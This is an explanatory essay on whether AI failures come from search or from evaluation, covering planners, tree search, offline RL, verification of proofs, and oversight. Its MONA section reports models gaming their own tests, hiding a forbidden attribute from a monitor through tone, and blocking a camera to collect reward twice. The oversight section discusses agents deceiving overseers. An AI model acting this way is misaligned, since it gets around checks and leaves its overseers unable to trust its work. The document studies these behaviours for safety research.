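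Running the search for longer didn't help. In a smaller test of 50 episodes per setting, the original planner solved 70%, 66% and 68% of OGBench-Cube episodes with 15, 30 and 60 rounds, respectively. We would expect this under either explanation, because the method narrows its sampling each round. Later rounds mostly resample the region it has already chosen, whether it got there by chance or because of the cost function. Drawing more candidates in the first round would test coverage better, but Gao and colleagues kept that number at 300.

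They also prove that a search can fail even with a perfect evaluator. Suppose an action has m components, each between 0 and 1, and only actions within a distance ε of some unknown target succeed. The evaluator tells the planner whether an action succeeds, and nothing else. If every target is equally likely, the chance that n attempts and a final choice include a success is at most

(n + 1)·c·εᵐ

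where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. With 9,000 attempts, ten components and ε = 0.2, this is about 0.2%.

The search is hard here because the evaluator gives every failed action the same score. An evaluator that gave near misses a better score than other failures would guide the planner towards the target. The robot planner's cost varies among failed plans, so the theorem doesn't show that its failures come from search.

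Two checks would distinguish between the explanations on OGBench-Cube. Logging the candidates in all 30 rounds would show whether good ones appear and then disappear. An engineer could also add a sequence known to work to the first round and check whether it is among the 30 selected by cost. This applies Ng's test within the search.

Jia and colleagues found that their planner's predictions were nearly useless on robot-arm tasks, while perfect predictions made only a modest difference here. The two planners are built in much the same way, yet the results differed, so a diagnosis on one task is a poor guide to another.

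### How accurate must the evaluator be?

Language models can also search through partial solutions. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how the benefit depends on the evaluator, which they call a discriminator. A small language model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and short programs for school mathematics problems. They compared three ways of using the discriminator:

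- Reranking scores several complete answers and returns the best, as in best-of-N.
- Iterative correction has the model revise its best answer over several rounds.
- Tree search builds an answer step by step and keeps extending the partial answer with the highest score.

The researchers controlled the discriminator's accuracy by taking the true score of each answer, between 0 and 1, and randomly replacing some scores s with 1 − s. Reranking improved steadily as accuracy rose. Tree search did worse than both other methods at 80% accuracy or below, but at 90% it improved sharply and started to beat them. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

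One likely reason is that tree search rates a step by its best-scoring completion. Suppose a bad step has five completions, all wrong. If the evaluator is 80% accurate, there is a 67% chance that it scores at least one of them as right. At 90% accuracy the chance is 41%, and at 95% it is 23%. Tree search runs this kind of risk at every step, rather than once per problem as reranking does.

Most real discriminators were less than 90% accurate. Given a correct and a wrong answer, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time on the two sets of database queries and 93.8% of the time on the mathematics problems. CodeLlama-13B did so between 49% and 62% of the time.

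Even with a perfect discriminator, tree search wasn't reliable. On the harder set of database queries, iterative correction solved 25 problems that tree search didn't. In 12 of them, tree search had to choose between partial answers with the same score and chose wrongly. This often happened early, when every option still scored zero.

The 90% threshold may not apply to other systems. The simulated errors are random and independent, while a real evaluator tends to repeat its mistakes. The models are also from 2023, and today's are much better at writing and judging answers.

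Newer studies also find that the evaluator matters, but they don't confirm a fixed threshold. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with two evaluators, a specialised reward model and Llama itself. Every search method scored substantially lower when Llama, the weaker evaluator, judged its own work. The paper's own tree search still had the best average and came first on three of the four tasks. It drops the opening steps it has already explored heavily, which may make it less dependent on the evaluator. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tree search works best where a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and coding.

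A better evaluator can also make extra candidates worthwhile. The web agent in *Best-of-Q* gained nothing from more than three candidate actions per step. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model judged the candidates at each step. Going from one candidate to nine raised the success rate on two agent benchmarks, by 7 points on TauBench (to 55.7%) and by 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench (to 54.3%).

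Evaluation and search can both fail in the same system. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025) tested language models on puzzles that they could solve only by asking for missing information. An unreliable evaluator limited how much search helped, but weaker models also often proposed no good question for the evaluator to choose.

### When symbolic search beats a language model's plan

Search is most useful when an exact check is available. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that answers requests by calling software tools. The agent represents each tool by its preconditions, which must hold before the call, and its effects. For example, a weather forecast tool needs coordinates and a date, and another tool can supply the coordinates. A language model turns the user's request into goals, and a breadth-first search looks for the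 shortest sequence of calls that achieves them. A language model then fills in the details.

To measure what the search contributes, they had a language model write the plan from the same description of goals and tools. The software checked this plan and allowed one correction. They also tried a simpler program that works backwards from each goal to the calls it depends on. This program does not check whether one call undoes what another needs, for example by switching off a phone's mobile connection before the agent sends a message. The table gives the scores with gpt-oss-20b.

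| Planner | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 81.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 61.4 |
| Working backwards | 78.1 | 57.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| Language model | 64.4 | 53.6 | 42.0 | 53.5 |

With gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B, breadth-first search scored 4.4 to 16.8 points higher than the language model's plans on every measure. With the stronger GPT-5 mini, the difference ranged from −0.1 to 4.8 points, and only the ToolSandbox result was clearly more than chance. So symbolic search is most useful when the language model is a weak planner.

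Most of the benefit came from working out the dependencies correctly, which the simpler program also does. Breadth-first search clearly beat that program, by 8.9 points, only on the ToolSandbox tasks where a tool needs the device to be in certain states and one call can undo another.

An agent needs more than the rules to plan well. On the same tasks, an ordinary tool-calling agent scored 62.8, or 79.6 with the rules added to its prompt, while the system with breadth-first search scored 98.4. But someone has to write the rules first, and the whole system used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent.

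A language model that can't find a valid plan may have missed one. If the breadth-first search examines every reachable state without finding a plan, none exists under the description of the tools, so a search failure is ruled out. But if that description leaves out something a tool can do, a request may seem impossible when it isn't, and the error is in the world model. If the search reaches its limit of 2,048 states before it finds a plan or examines every reachable state, a plan may still exist.

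### Agents that learn values but don't plan

Many agents don't plan when they act. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything new during training. It first learns a value function from the record, then trains a policy to choose actions that the value function rates highly, a step called policy extraction. Researchers had usually blamed poor results on the value function.

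Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested this by varying the amount of data for each step separately. They might train the value function on all the data and the policy on a tenth of it, or the reverse. If performance rises with more policy data but hardly changes with more value data, the policy is limiting performance. They completed 15,488 training runs on eight simulated tasks, using several methods for each step.

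The table shows average scores for two tasks. In the first, a simulated body learns to walk from records of random-looking exploration. In the second, a four-legged robot has to cross a large maze. IQL and SARSA are two ways of learning the value function.

| Task and value method | Imitate the better actions | Follow the value function uphill | Sample several actions, take the best |
|---|---|---|---|
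| Walker, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Maze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Maze, SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the eight tasks, the choice of extraction method usually mattered more than the choice of value method. On the walking task, changing the extraction method could double the score, while changing the value method made little difference. The exception was the maze, where a reward comes only at the end of a long route and no extraction method worked with SARSA's value function.

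A policy that does badly with a good value function looks like a use failure. The evidence for that is better here than in the language models Luo and colleagues studied, where the decoded values may have played no part in the choice. The researchers trained this value function themselves, and a different extraction method produced a much better policy from it. But part of the fault may be a search failure, because imitation can only produce actions within the range of those in the record, so a better action outside that range is never an option.

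The other common limit was generalization, or how well the policy handles situations that the record doesn't cover. Park and colleagues compared policies with an expert's in three kinds of situation: those in the training data, similar ones held back from training, and those the policy got itself into. Performance improved when the agents continued learning by acting, but in many tasks errors shrank only in the situations the policy got itself into. The policies had apparently already learned what they could about familiar situations.

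The value function could still help in unfamiliar ones. In many tasks, adjusting each action slightly in the direction that the value function rated higher improved results without any retraining:

new action = action + β × (slope of the value function at that action)

Here β sets the size of the adjustment. If the value function had been badly wrong in those situations, following it should have made the actions worse.

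The study compares existing, imperfect value methods with one another. Two methods that share a weakness will give similar results. The experiments show that engineers could make better use of the value functions they already had, but not how much a perfect value function would help.

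## Oversight: judging work and finding its flaws

People who oversee an AI system usually let it search for a proof, a program or a plan, then evaluate the result themselves or have another model do it. When Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed training AI systems with reward models, they stated the assumption behind this arrangement, which is that for many tasks, judging outcomes is easier than producing good behaviour.

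Even an overseer who is more capable than the agent can be at a disadvantage, because the agent has information that the overseer lacks about how it produced the work. Suppose a company asks a coding agent for an original program, and the agent copies one from an obscure public repository and renames the variables. The agent had to find only one program to copy. An overseer who sees only the result would have to compare it with every public program to be sure it's original, and being a better programmer hardly helps with that.

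If the overseer's approval is the reward, training reinforces any trick the overseer misses, just as a wider search finds the answers that a reward model overrates. Showing the overseer which files the agent opened would expose the copying in this case, but not if the agent had memorised the program during training. The overseer could also ask the agent for an explanation, but one that reveals the copying lowers the agent's reward. Training on approval alone therefore discourages honest explanations.

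### Is judging really easier?

Checking a finished sudoku takes much less time than solving one. Sudoku belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The existence of this class doesn't show that checking is easy in general, because the class excludes problems whose solutions are hard to check.

For some tasks, producing work is clearly easier than judging it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop. For example, a program might test one number after another until it finds a counterexample to an unsettled conjecture. To know whether that program will stop, the overseer would have to settle the conjecture.

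Defenders of the assumption reply that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. The overseer can ask for a program that comes with a proof that it halts, and send back anything too hard to follow. Evidence from the producer can make work much easier to check. Someone given only the product of two large primes may need a very long time to show that it has exactly two prime factors, but can check this quickly if the sender includes the primes.

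An overseer who sends back work they can't follow will sometimes reject the best solution. They may also accept a program that seems certain to halt but doesn't, because they see no reason to send it back. The usual answer is that someone else can point out the mistake, which the overseer then only has to confirm. Finding a security hole in a large program may take months, while confirming that a particular input breaks it may take minutes.

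Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formally study a similar difference in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. In their terms, program analysis finds true statements about what a program does, and verification checks statements that someone has supplied. They prove that both have limits and give a precise sense in which analysis is harder.

It is often easy to confirm that a program has a particular flaw, but much harder to confirm that it has none. If an overseer fixes every reported flaw until the reports stop, the program may be sound, or it may still have flaws of a kind that nobody reports.

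### What buyers don't notice

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) argues from everyday purchases that people are poor at checking what others make for them. He is responding to Paul Christiano's view, as Wentworth understands it, that people will delegate much alignment research to AI because its results will be easy to check. Wentworth thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would find faults that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. One of his examples is a desk and screen that hold his neck at a bad angle, which he discovers only when his neck hurts. Sellers have little reason to fix faults that buyers overlook. He expects AI-produced alignment research to have hidden faults too.

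Several replies under Wentworth's post object that he is arguing against the claim that verification is generally easy, rather than the claim that it is easier than generation. A buyer may miss many of a refrigerator's faults and still do far better by buying one than by building one. The missed faults would count against "verification is easier than generation" only if building a better refrigerator were easier than noticing what's wrong with this one. Some replies also deny that Christiano holds the stronger view that verification is generally easy.

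Wentworth answers that the comparison isn't enough for a dangerous AI system. If survival depends on one property that overseers can't check, such as whether the system is deceiving them, being able to check all the others doesn't help. One critic responds that overseers who can detect some kinds of deception learn how often their training methods produce it, and can change the methods. This helps if the detectable kinds tend to appear along with the undetectable ones, but neither side has data on whether they do.

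Some properties are hard to check because nobody can say exactly what they are. Wentworth can't write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for his long-term values. If he were given a proof that it is, he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about those values were right. One reply points out that more computing power wouldn't help, because there is no definite question to answer. The problem is milder for software. He could have a contractor's code checked against a formal specification, but writing the specification may take as much work as writing the code.

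The dispute mixes claims that deserve different verdicts.

| Claim | How it fares |
|---|---|
| Checking one piece of work is easier than producing it | Often true, especially if the producer supplies evidence and the overseer can refuse unclear work |
| One procedure can check every piece of work of a given kind | False for halting and many other properties of programs |
| An overseer can check for a property that nobody can specify | No support from the argument about NP, and people may approve the wrong thing |

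Wentworth could easily judge that a sore neck is bad. He missed the fault in his desk because he hadn't thought to check the angle of the screen.

### Finding a flaw is a search

Someone judging a proof considers possible flaws and decides how serious each one is. They can approve a bad proof because they never considered the fatal flaw, or because they noticed it and thought it harmless. In the first case, a search failure inside the evaluation causes the wrong verdict, just as overlooking an opponent's reply makes a chess program overrate its move.

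Expert graders also miss flaws. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematical experts grade every step of 200 solutions that language models wrote to recent competition problems. The grading took over 500 hours and included three rounds of review. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, later reviewed the same solutions and relabeled five from valid to invalid.

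One of the five was about dividing a rectangle into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution claimed that every cut must then run all the way across, which is false. If a square is cut in half horizontally and only the lower half is then cut vertically, no three pieces share a corner, but the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square. The original graders had accepted the claim, although anyone can check this counterexample in a minute.

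Nie and colleagues built a system called OSVerify that separates the search for errors from the judgement of each one:

1. A language model splits the solution into two parts, and usually splits each part once more.
2. An error proposer looks at the whole solution and at each part in turn, and lists possible errors. It always has the full problem and solution in view.
3. A validator takes one proposed error at a time and labels it not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times per error.
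4. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any of its errors received. The system rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

They designed it for settings where valid solutions are rare and experts have little time to read candidates. The threshold must keep the share of valid solutions wrongly rejected below a limit, such as 5%. Within that limit, the aim is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible. If a fraction p of the candidates is valid, and the system rejects a fraction T of the invalid ones and F of the valid ones, the number that an expert reads for each valid solution kept is

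1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F))

The table compares OSVerify with having the same model, gpt-oss-120b, judge the whole solution 16 times. It gives the share of invalid solutions each method rejects when it may wrongly reject at most 5% of valid ones. Putnam100 uses problems from a university mathematics competition, and FirstProof-Eval uses research problems.

| Test set | Judging the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
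|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If 5% of candidates are valid, the Putnam100 figures mean that an expert reads about 13 solutions for each valid one with the ordinary judge, 7 with OSVerify, and 3 with the trained validator.

Each test set has only 35 to 50 valid solutions, so a 5% limit allows just one or two wrong rejections, and a single solution can move the threshold. Nie and colleagues also set the table's thresholds on the same solutions they tested. For Putnam100, they repeated the test with a threshold set on 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while the ordinary judge couldn't reject any solution without risking too many wrong rejections.

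Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. When both used about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, the ordinary judge rejected 41.4% of invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 86.2%. Raising the number of whole-solution judgements from 16 to 64 didn't help. More votes give a better estimate of how often the model will reject a solution, but they don't make it examine a part it keeps overlooking.

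### Which half of the overseer is weak?

Training the validator works as a component replacement test because the proposed errors stayed the same. On Putnam100, a better validator raised the rejection rate from 70.4% to 89.6%, so the proposer had already found errors in many of the bad solutions that had previously passed.

A validator can also let bad solutions through by giving harmless errors too much weight. Suppose an imaginary error in a valid proof gets 15 of 16 votes. To keep that proof, the threshold for rejection has to be higher than 15 votes, so every invalid proof whose real error got 15 votes or fewer also passes. This probably explains the most extreme result. When Nie and colleagues allowed no valid solutions to be rejected on Putnam100, the untrained system rejected none of the invalid solutions, and the trained one rejected 85.8%.

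Training the validator did not improve results on the Hard2Verify solutions. Nie and colleagues explain that the untrained validator had already reached the limit set by the proposer. About 15% of invalid solutions still passed, and catching those would require a better search for errors. Splitting the solutions into smaller parts helped, but most of the gain came from the first two rounds.

They also compared the two kinds of judgement directly on FirstProof-Eval. gpt-oss-120b's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for single named errors. The comparison somewhat favours named errors because it includes only errors that the proposer found, so a flaw that the model never noticed can lower the figure for whole solutions but not for named errors. The labelling also differed, with people labelling the solutions and a stronger language model labelling the errors.

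With frontier models in both roles, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, each of which claimed to solve a central mathematical problem. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after corrections. OSVerify also found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, an old problem in number theory. These cases show that reviewers had been overlooking real errors, but not how many errors OSVerify missed or how many false alarms the experts had to read.

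### Missed or misjudged?

To find out why an overseer approved flawed work, an engineer can point out the flaw and ask for a new verdict. If the overseer now rejects the work, it had probably missed the flaw. If it still approves, it either judges the flaw unimportant or rejects the objection. Earlier research that Nie and colleagues cite found that language models often can't locate a mistake in reasoning but can correct it once told where it is, so their problem was mainly one of search.

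The engineer also needs to test sound work with an invented flaw, because some overseers give in to any objection.

| Real flaw pointed out | Invented flaw pointed out | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Now rejects | Still approves | The overseer had missed the flaw |
| Still approves | Still approves | The overseer doesn't think the flaw is serious |
| Now rejects | Now rejects | The overseer gives in to objections, so the test shows little |
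| Still approves | Now rejects | The overseer is bad at judging flaws |

Suppose an overseer approves 100 flawed proofs, then rejects 70 of them when told about the flaw. It also rejects 20 of 100 sound proofs when told about an invented flaw. Let m be the share of real flaws that it properly recognises once told. If it also gives in 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise a real flaw, then m + 0.2(1 − m) = 0.7, so m is about 0.63 and roughly 63 of the 100 approvals were search failures.

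The test also depends on how much the engineer reveals. Pointing to a line in the proof tests whether the overseer had looked there carefully. Naming the error tests whether the overseer can confirm it, and explaining the consequences does part of the overseer's judging. An engineer who reveals the line, the error and the consequences one at a time can see which one changes the verdict. In OSVerify, the proposer explains why each error might invalidate the solution, so the validator starts with all three.

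The overseer's notes may make the test unnecessary. In one solution that Pandit and colleagues examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. Another model, Seed-OSS-36B, approved the step without mentioning the gap, which suggests it hadn't noticed the problem. If the model had written that the gap was unimportant, a better search for flaws would not have helped.

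An overseer who misses flaws may need a checklist, smaller pieces of work to review, or a colleague with different expertise. An overseer who finds flaws but misjudges how serious they are needs practice with examples of serious and harmless ones.

### Do models check better than they solve?

Pandit and colleagues compared how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve problems and check solutions by having each model grade the steps of its own solutions. The solve rate is the share of steps that human experts marked correct, and the verification rate is the share on which the model's grade agreed with the experts'. The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems, and they suggest that a good verifier may not have to be as capable as the model it checks.

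This comparison favours verification. A verifier that marks every step correct agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that were correct, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. Another verifier will do better if the wrong steps it catches outnumber the correct steps it flags as wrong.

Even a very poor verifier's agreement with the experts can exceed the solve rate. Of the 1,860 steps in the whole collection, 58% were correct. The published scores of Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. It would therefore agree with the experts on about 61% of steps (0.58 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.10), which is above the solve rate.

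The grading rules increase the advantage because the experts also marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. If step 4 of a ten-step proof is wrong and every later step depends on it, the solve rate is 30%. A verifier that finds the mistake can mark all the later steps wrong too and reach 100%, while one that misses it still gets 30%.

The share of wrong steps that an overseer catches is more informative for oversight, provided it doesn't flag too many correct ones. By this measure, many of the 29 models that Pandit and colleagues tested did badly. The weaker models marked almost every step correct, so they missed nearly all the mistakes. They were roughly the same models that are worse at solving hard problems. Checking may therefore require a certain level of skill at solving.

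Longer reasoning helped models find mistakes much more than repeated quick judgements did. Switching gpt-oss-20B from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest raised its combined score for accepting right steps and catching wrong ones from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 judgements at the lowest setting brought almost no improvement. Extra votes on whole solutions had a similarly small effect in the OSVerify study.

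### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Factual questions allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can control what a model has learned. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an invented disease. They then asked each model to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

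The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. With enough training, most of them could do both, and the gap closed. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models lost much of their ability to produce the answers and less of their ability to recognise them. So a model can be better at judging facts than at producing them at some points in training and not at others.

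Changing a fact caused a different problem. After training on a new cure, the models named the new one but still confirmed the old one as correct. Nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer was now wrong. Davidson and colleagues found a weaker form of this problem in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. Asked which song held a given chart position in a given week, these models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that position in a neighbouring week. An overseer with this fault could approve an outdated answer even though it would give the current one if asked directly.

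The same study tested these models on real facts that varied in obscurity. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting was right 50% of the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model judges each claim independently.

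| Model's verdict | Probability |
|---|---|
| Accepts only the right score | 70.4% |
| Accepts only the wrong score | 2.4% |
| Accepts both | 9.6% |
| Rejects both | 17.6% |

The model is clearly useful as a judge here, though the gap between judging and producing answers is smaller than the raw figures suggest, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the score of a game. The model's average accuracy as a judge was 84% (from 80% and 88%), which is 68% of the way from guessing to perfect, compared with 50% for producing the score. The advantage was also limited to moderately obscure facts, since the models were good at both tasks on well-known facts and bad at both on very obscure ones.

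These results concern the recall of single facts. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this gap from two others. In computational problems, checking a solution may take less work than finding it. In matters of taste, people recognise great writing they couldn't produce. A model that recognises a cure from its training data may not have the same advantage when it reviews a proof.

### Rewarding the forecast instead of the outcome

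An overseer may also have to judge a plan whose steps each look harmless. In multi-step reward hacking, a reinforcement learning agent learns a sequence of actions that can earn a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes the incentive for this, even if the overseer wouldn't recognise the hack.

Ordinary reinforcement learning increases the probability of a step according to

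reward for this step + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second part:

reward for this step + overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work. If a step makes a later measurement unreliable, the inflated reward from that measurement no longer reinforces the step.

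The invented example below shows the benefit and the drawback. Ordinary training favours the step with the highest measured reward, while MONA favours the one with the highest forecast.

| First step | Reward measured at the end | Overseer's forecast | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine preparation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Brilliant but puzzling move | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Tampering with the measurement | 12 | 0 | −5 |

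Ordinary training picks tampering, while MONA picks the routine step. MONA's choice avoids a loss of 5 but gives up the 6 extra points from the brilliant move. If tampering weren't possible, ordinary training would find the brilliant move and MONA still wouldn't. The overseer's evaluation failure then becomes a search failure for the agent, because training never makes the better plan likely.

Farquhar and colleagues first tested MONA on programming tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote its own tests, then a program that had to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the task well. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then programs that passed them but did badly on separate hidden tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the hidden tests. Both versions of the model tried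 writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

In a second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA version didn't do this, and changing an applicant's nationality had no real effect on its decisions.

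A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty doesn't seem to be why the model hid this information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, and the model still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The forecast must not use measured results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based the approval for each summary on whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision with it. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to that copy. Giving the overseer more accurate information about what works therefore brought the hack back.

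MONA also doesn't protect against a bad action that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent can also gain by making a poor step sound promising, so the overseer still has to find and judge the flaws in each step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. In early 2025, they thought the systems of the time didn't need MONA and recommended better monitoring first.

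The researchers measured the effect of poor forecasts in a small simulated world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. With accurate forecasts, an agent trained only one step ahead did the task properly. As the researchers added errors to the forecasts, the agent had to learn from measured rewards several steps ahead to do well. With too many steps, it learned to block the camera. Even with large errors, an intermediate number of steps gave good results without the hack. The researchers could find that number because they knew what the hack looked like, but an overseer of a more capable agent may not know what to look for.

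## Which failure limits current systems

Which failure limits an AI system depends largely on how well anyone can check its work. If a program can check answers exactly and quickly, it rejects the wrong ones, and the remaining difficulty is finding a right one. If checking is slow or covers only part of what matters, evaluation becomes the limit, because the evaluator either ranks options wrongly or takes too long to run on many of them. Some systems fail before search or evaluation begins because they misread their input.

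### Mathematics with an exact checker

A counterexample that Levent Alpöge presented in July 2026, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about maps built from polynomials. It said that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. The counterexample takes three complex numbers x, y and z and returns these three:

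- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking it takes two steps. The first is to compute the polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere. Because the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone near every point. The second is to confirm that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the input can't always be recovered from the output. Anyone can do the second step with pencil and paper.

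The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, says the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The determinant of a map of this degree could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all must cancel, while each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

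Tao also describes a construction that makes the search tiny. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic usually splits into three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs have the same product. Multiplication therefore can't be undone everywhere, although with a suitable normalisation it can be undone locally. The search is then for a three-dimensional slice of this map whose inputs behave like ordinary three-dimensional space. Up to symmetry, there are three kinds of slice to try, and one of them works. Mathematicians worked this out afterwards, so it isn't evidence of how the model found the example, but it shows how much a better way of proposing options can gain over sampling more of them.

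One famous success is little evidence of how often the search succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures this on a fixed list of 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For each one, an agent had one attempt, $300 and 72 hours to produce a proof or disproof in the proof language Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

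Lean accepts only correct proofs, so there is no selection loss. Pass@k is therefore the success rate a team would get from k attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets. The table includes both sets of attempts.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 |
| No. 1, which dates from 1931 | 2 of 4 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 |
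| No. 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

The 56 unresolved conjectures got about three attempts each. A model with a 63% chance of success on each attempt would still fail three times in a row 5% of the time, so three failures are only weak evidence about any one conjecture. But all 172 attempts failed, so the average success rate is unlikely to be above about 1.7%. Some of these conjectures may be resolved with more attempts, but most would probably need a better proposer.

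Bad judgement may still contribute. An agent that works for days has to decide which line of argument to pursue, and Lean can't assess whether an unfinished idea is promising. An agent can also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, for example because Lean's library lacks a standard result the argument uses.

An exact checker also doesn't verify that a proof answers the intended question. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes four Lean submissions for one conjecture. One was a complete proof and one proved only partial results. The other two had major problems and didn't state the theorem correctly in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid misstatements by fixing the Lean statement of each conjecture in advance and accepting only a proof of exactly that statement or its negation.

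Sometimes the conjecture is badly stated. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, gave GPT models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and a separate instance of the same model accepted 84% of them. But some of the counterexamples were trivial, such as a graph with a single point, and the people who posed the conjectures had probably meant to exclude them. No experts checked the solutions, so the accepted ones may include mistakes that the solver and the reviewer share.

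### Proofs that experts have to read

The First Proof project has experts judge proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's June 2026 test of four AI systems on ten research problems with no published solutions. Thirty experts refereed the systems' 39 solutions, with two or three referees for each. Seven problems received at least one solution that was flawless or needed only minor revisions. For two others, the best solution needed major revisions. On the last, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress. The best system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

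The third batch followed in October, with ten new problems and five systems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the referees' results:

| System | Correct solutions out of ten |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege (a set of instructions for Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 |
| Humanize | 0 |

Siege submitted nothing for five problems, so experts accepted 23 of at most 45 submitted solutions.

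It's hard to tell from these counts which failure caused the wrong solutions. If a system never found a correct proof, the loss formula counts that as a search failure. But submitting nothing is also an option, and for a mathematician it's usually better than a wrong proof. A system that submits a wrong proof when it could have submitted nothing has misjudged its own work, whatever else went wrong.

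The June referees' comments suggest that such misjudgements are common. Solutions often explained the routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest one, sometimes citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. One solution relied on a false lemma to which the referees could give a counterexample. In *Hard2Verify*, too, weaker models accepted most wrong steps when grading proofs.

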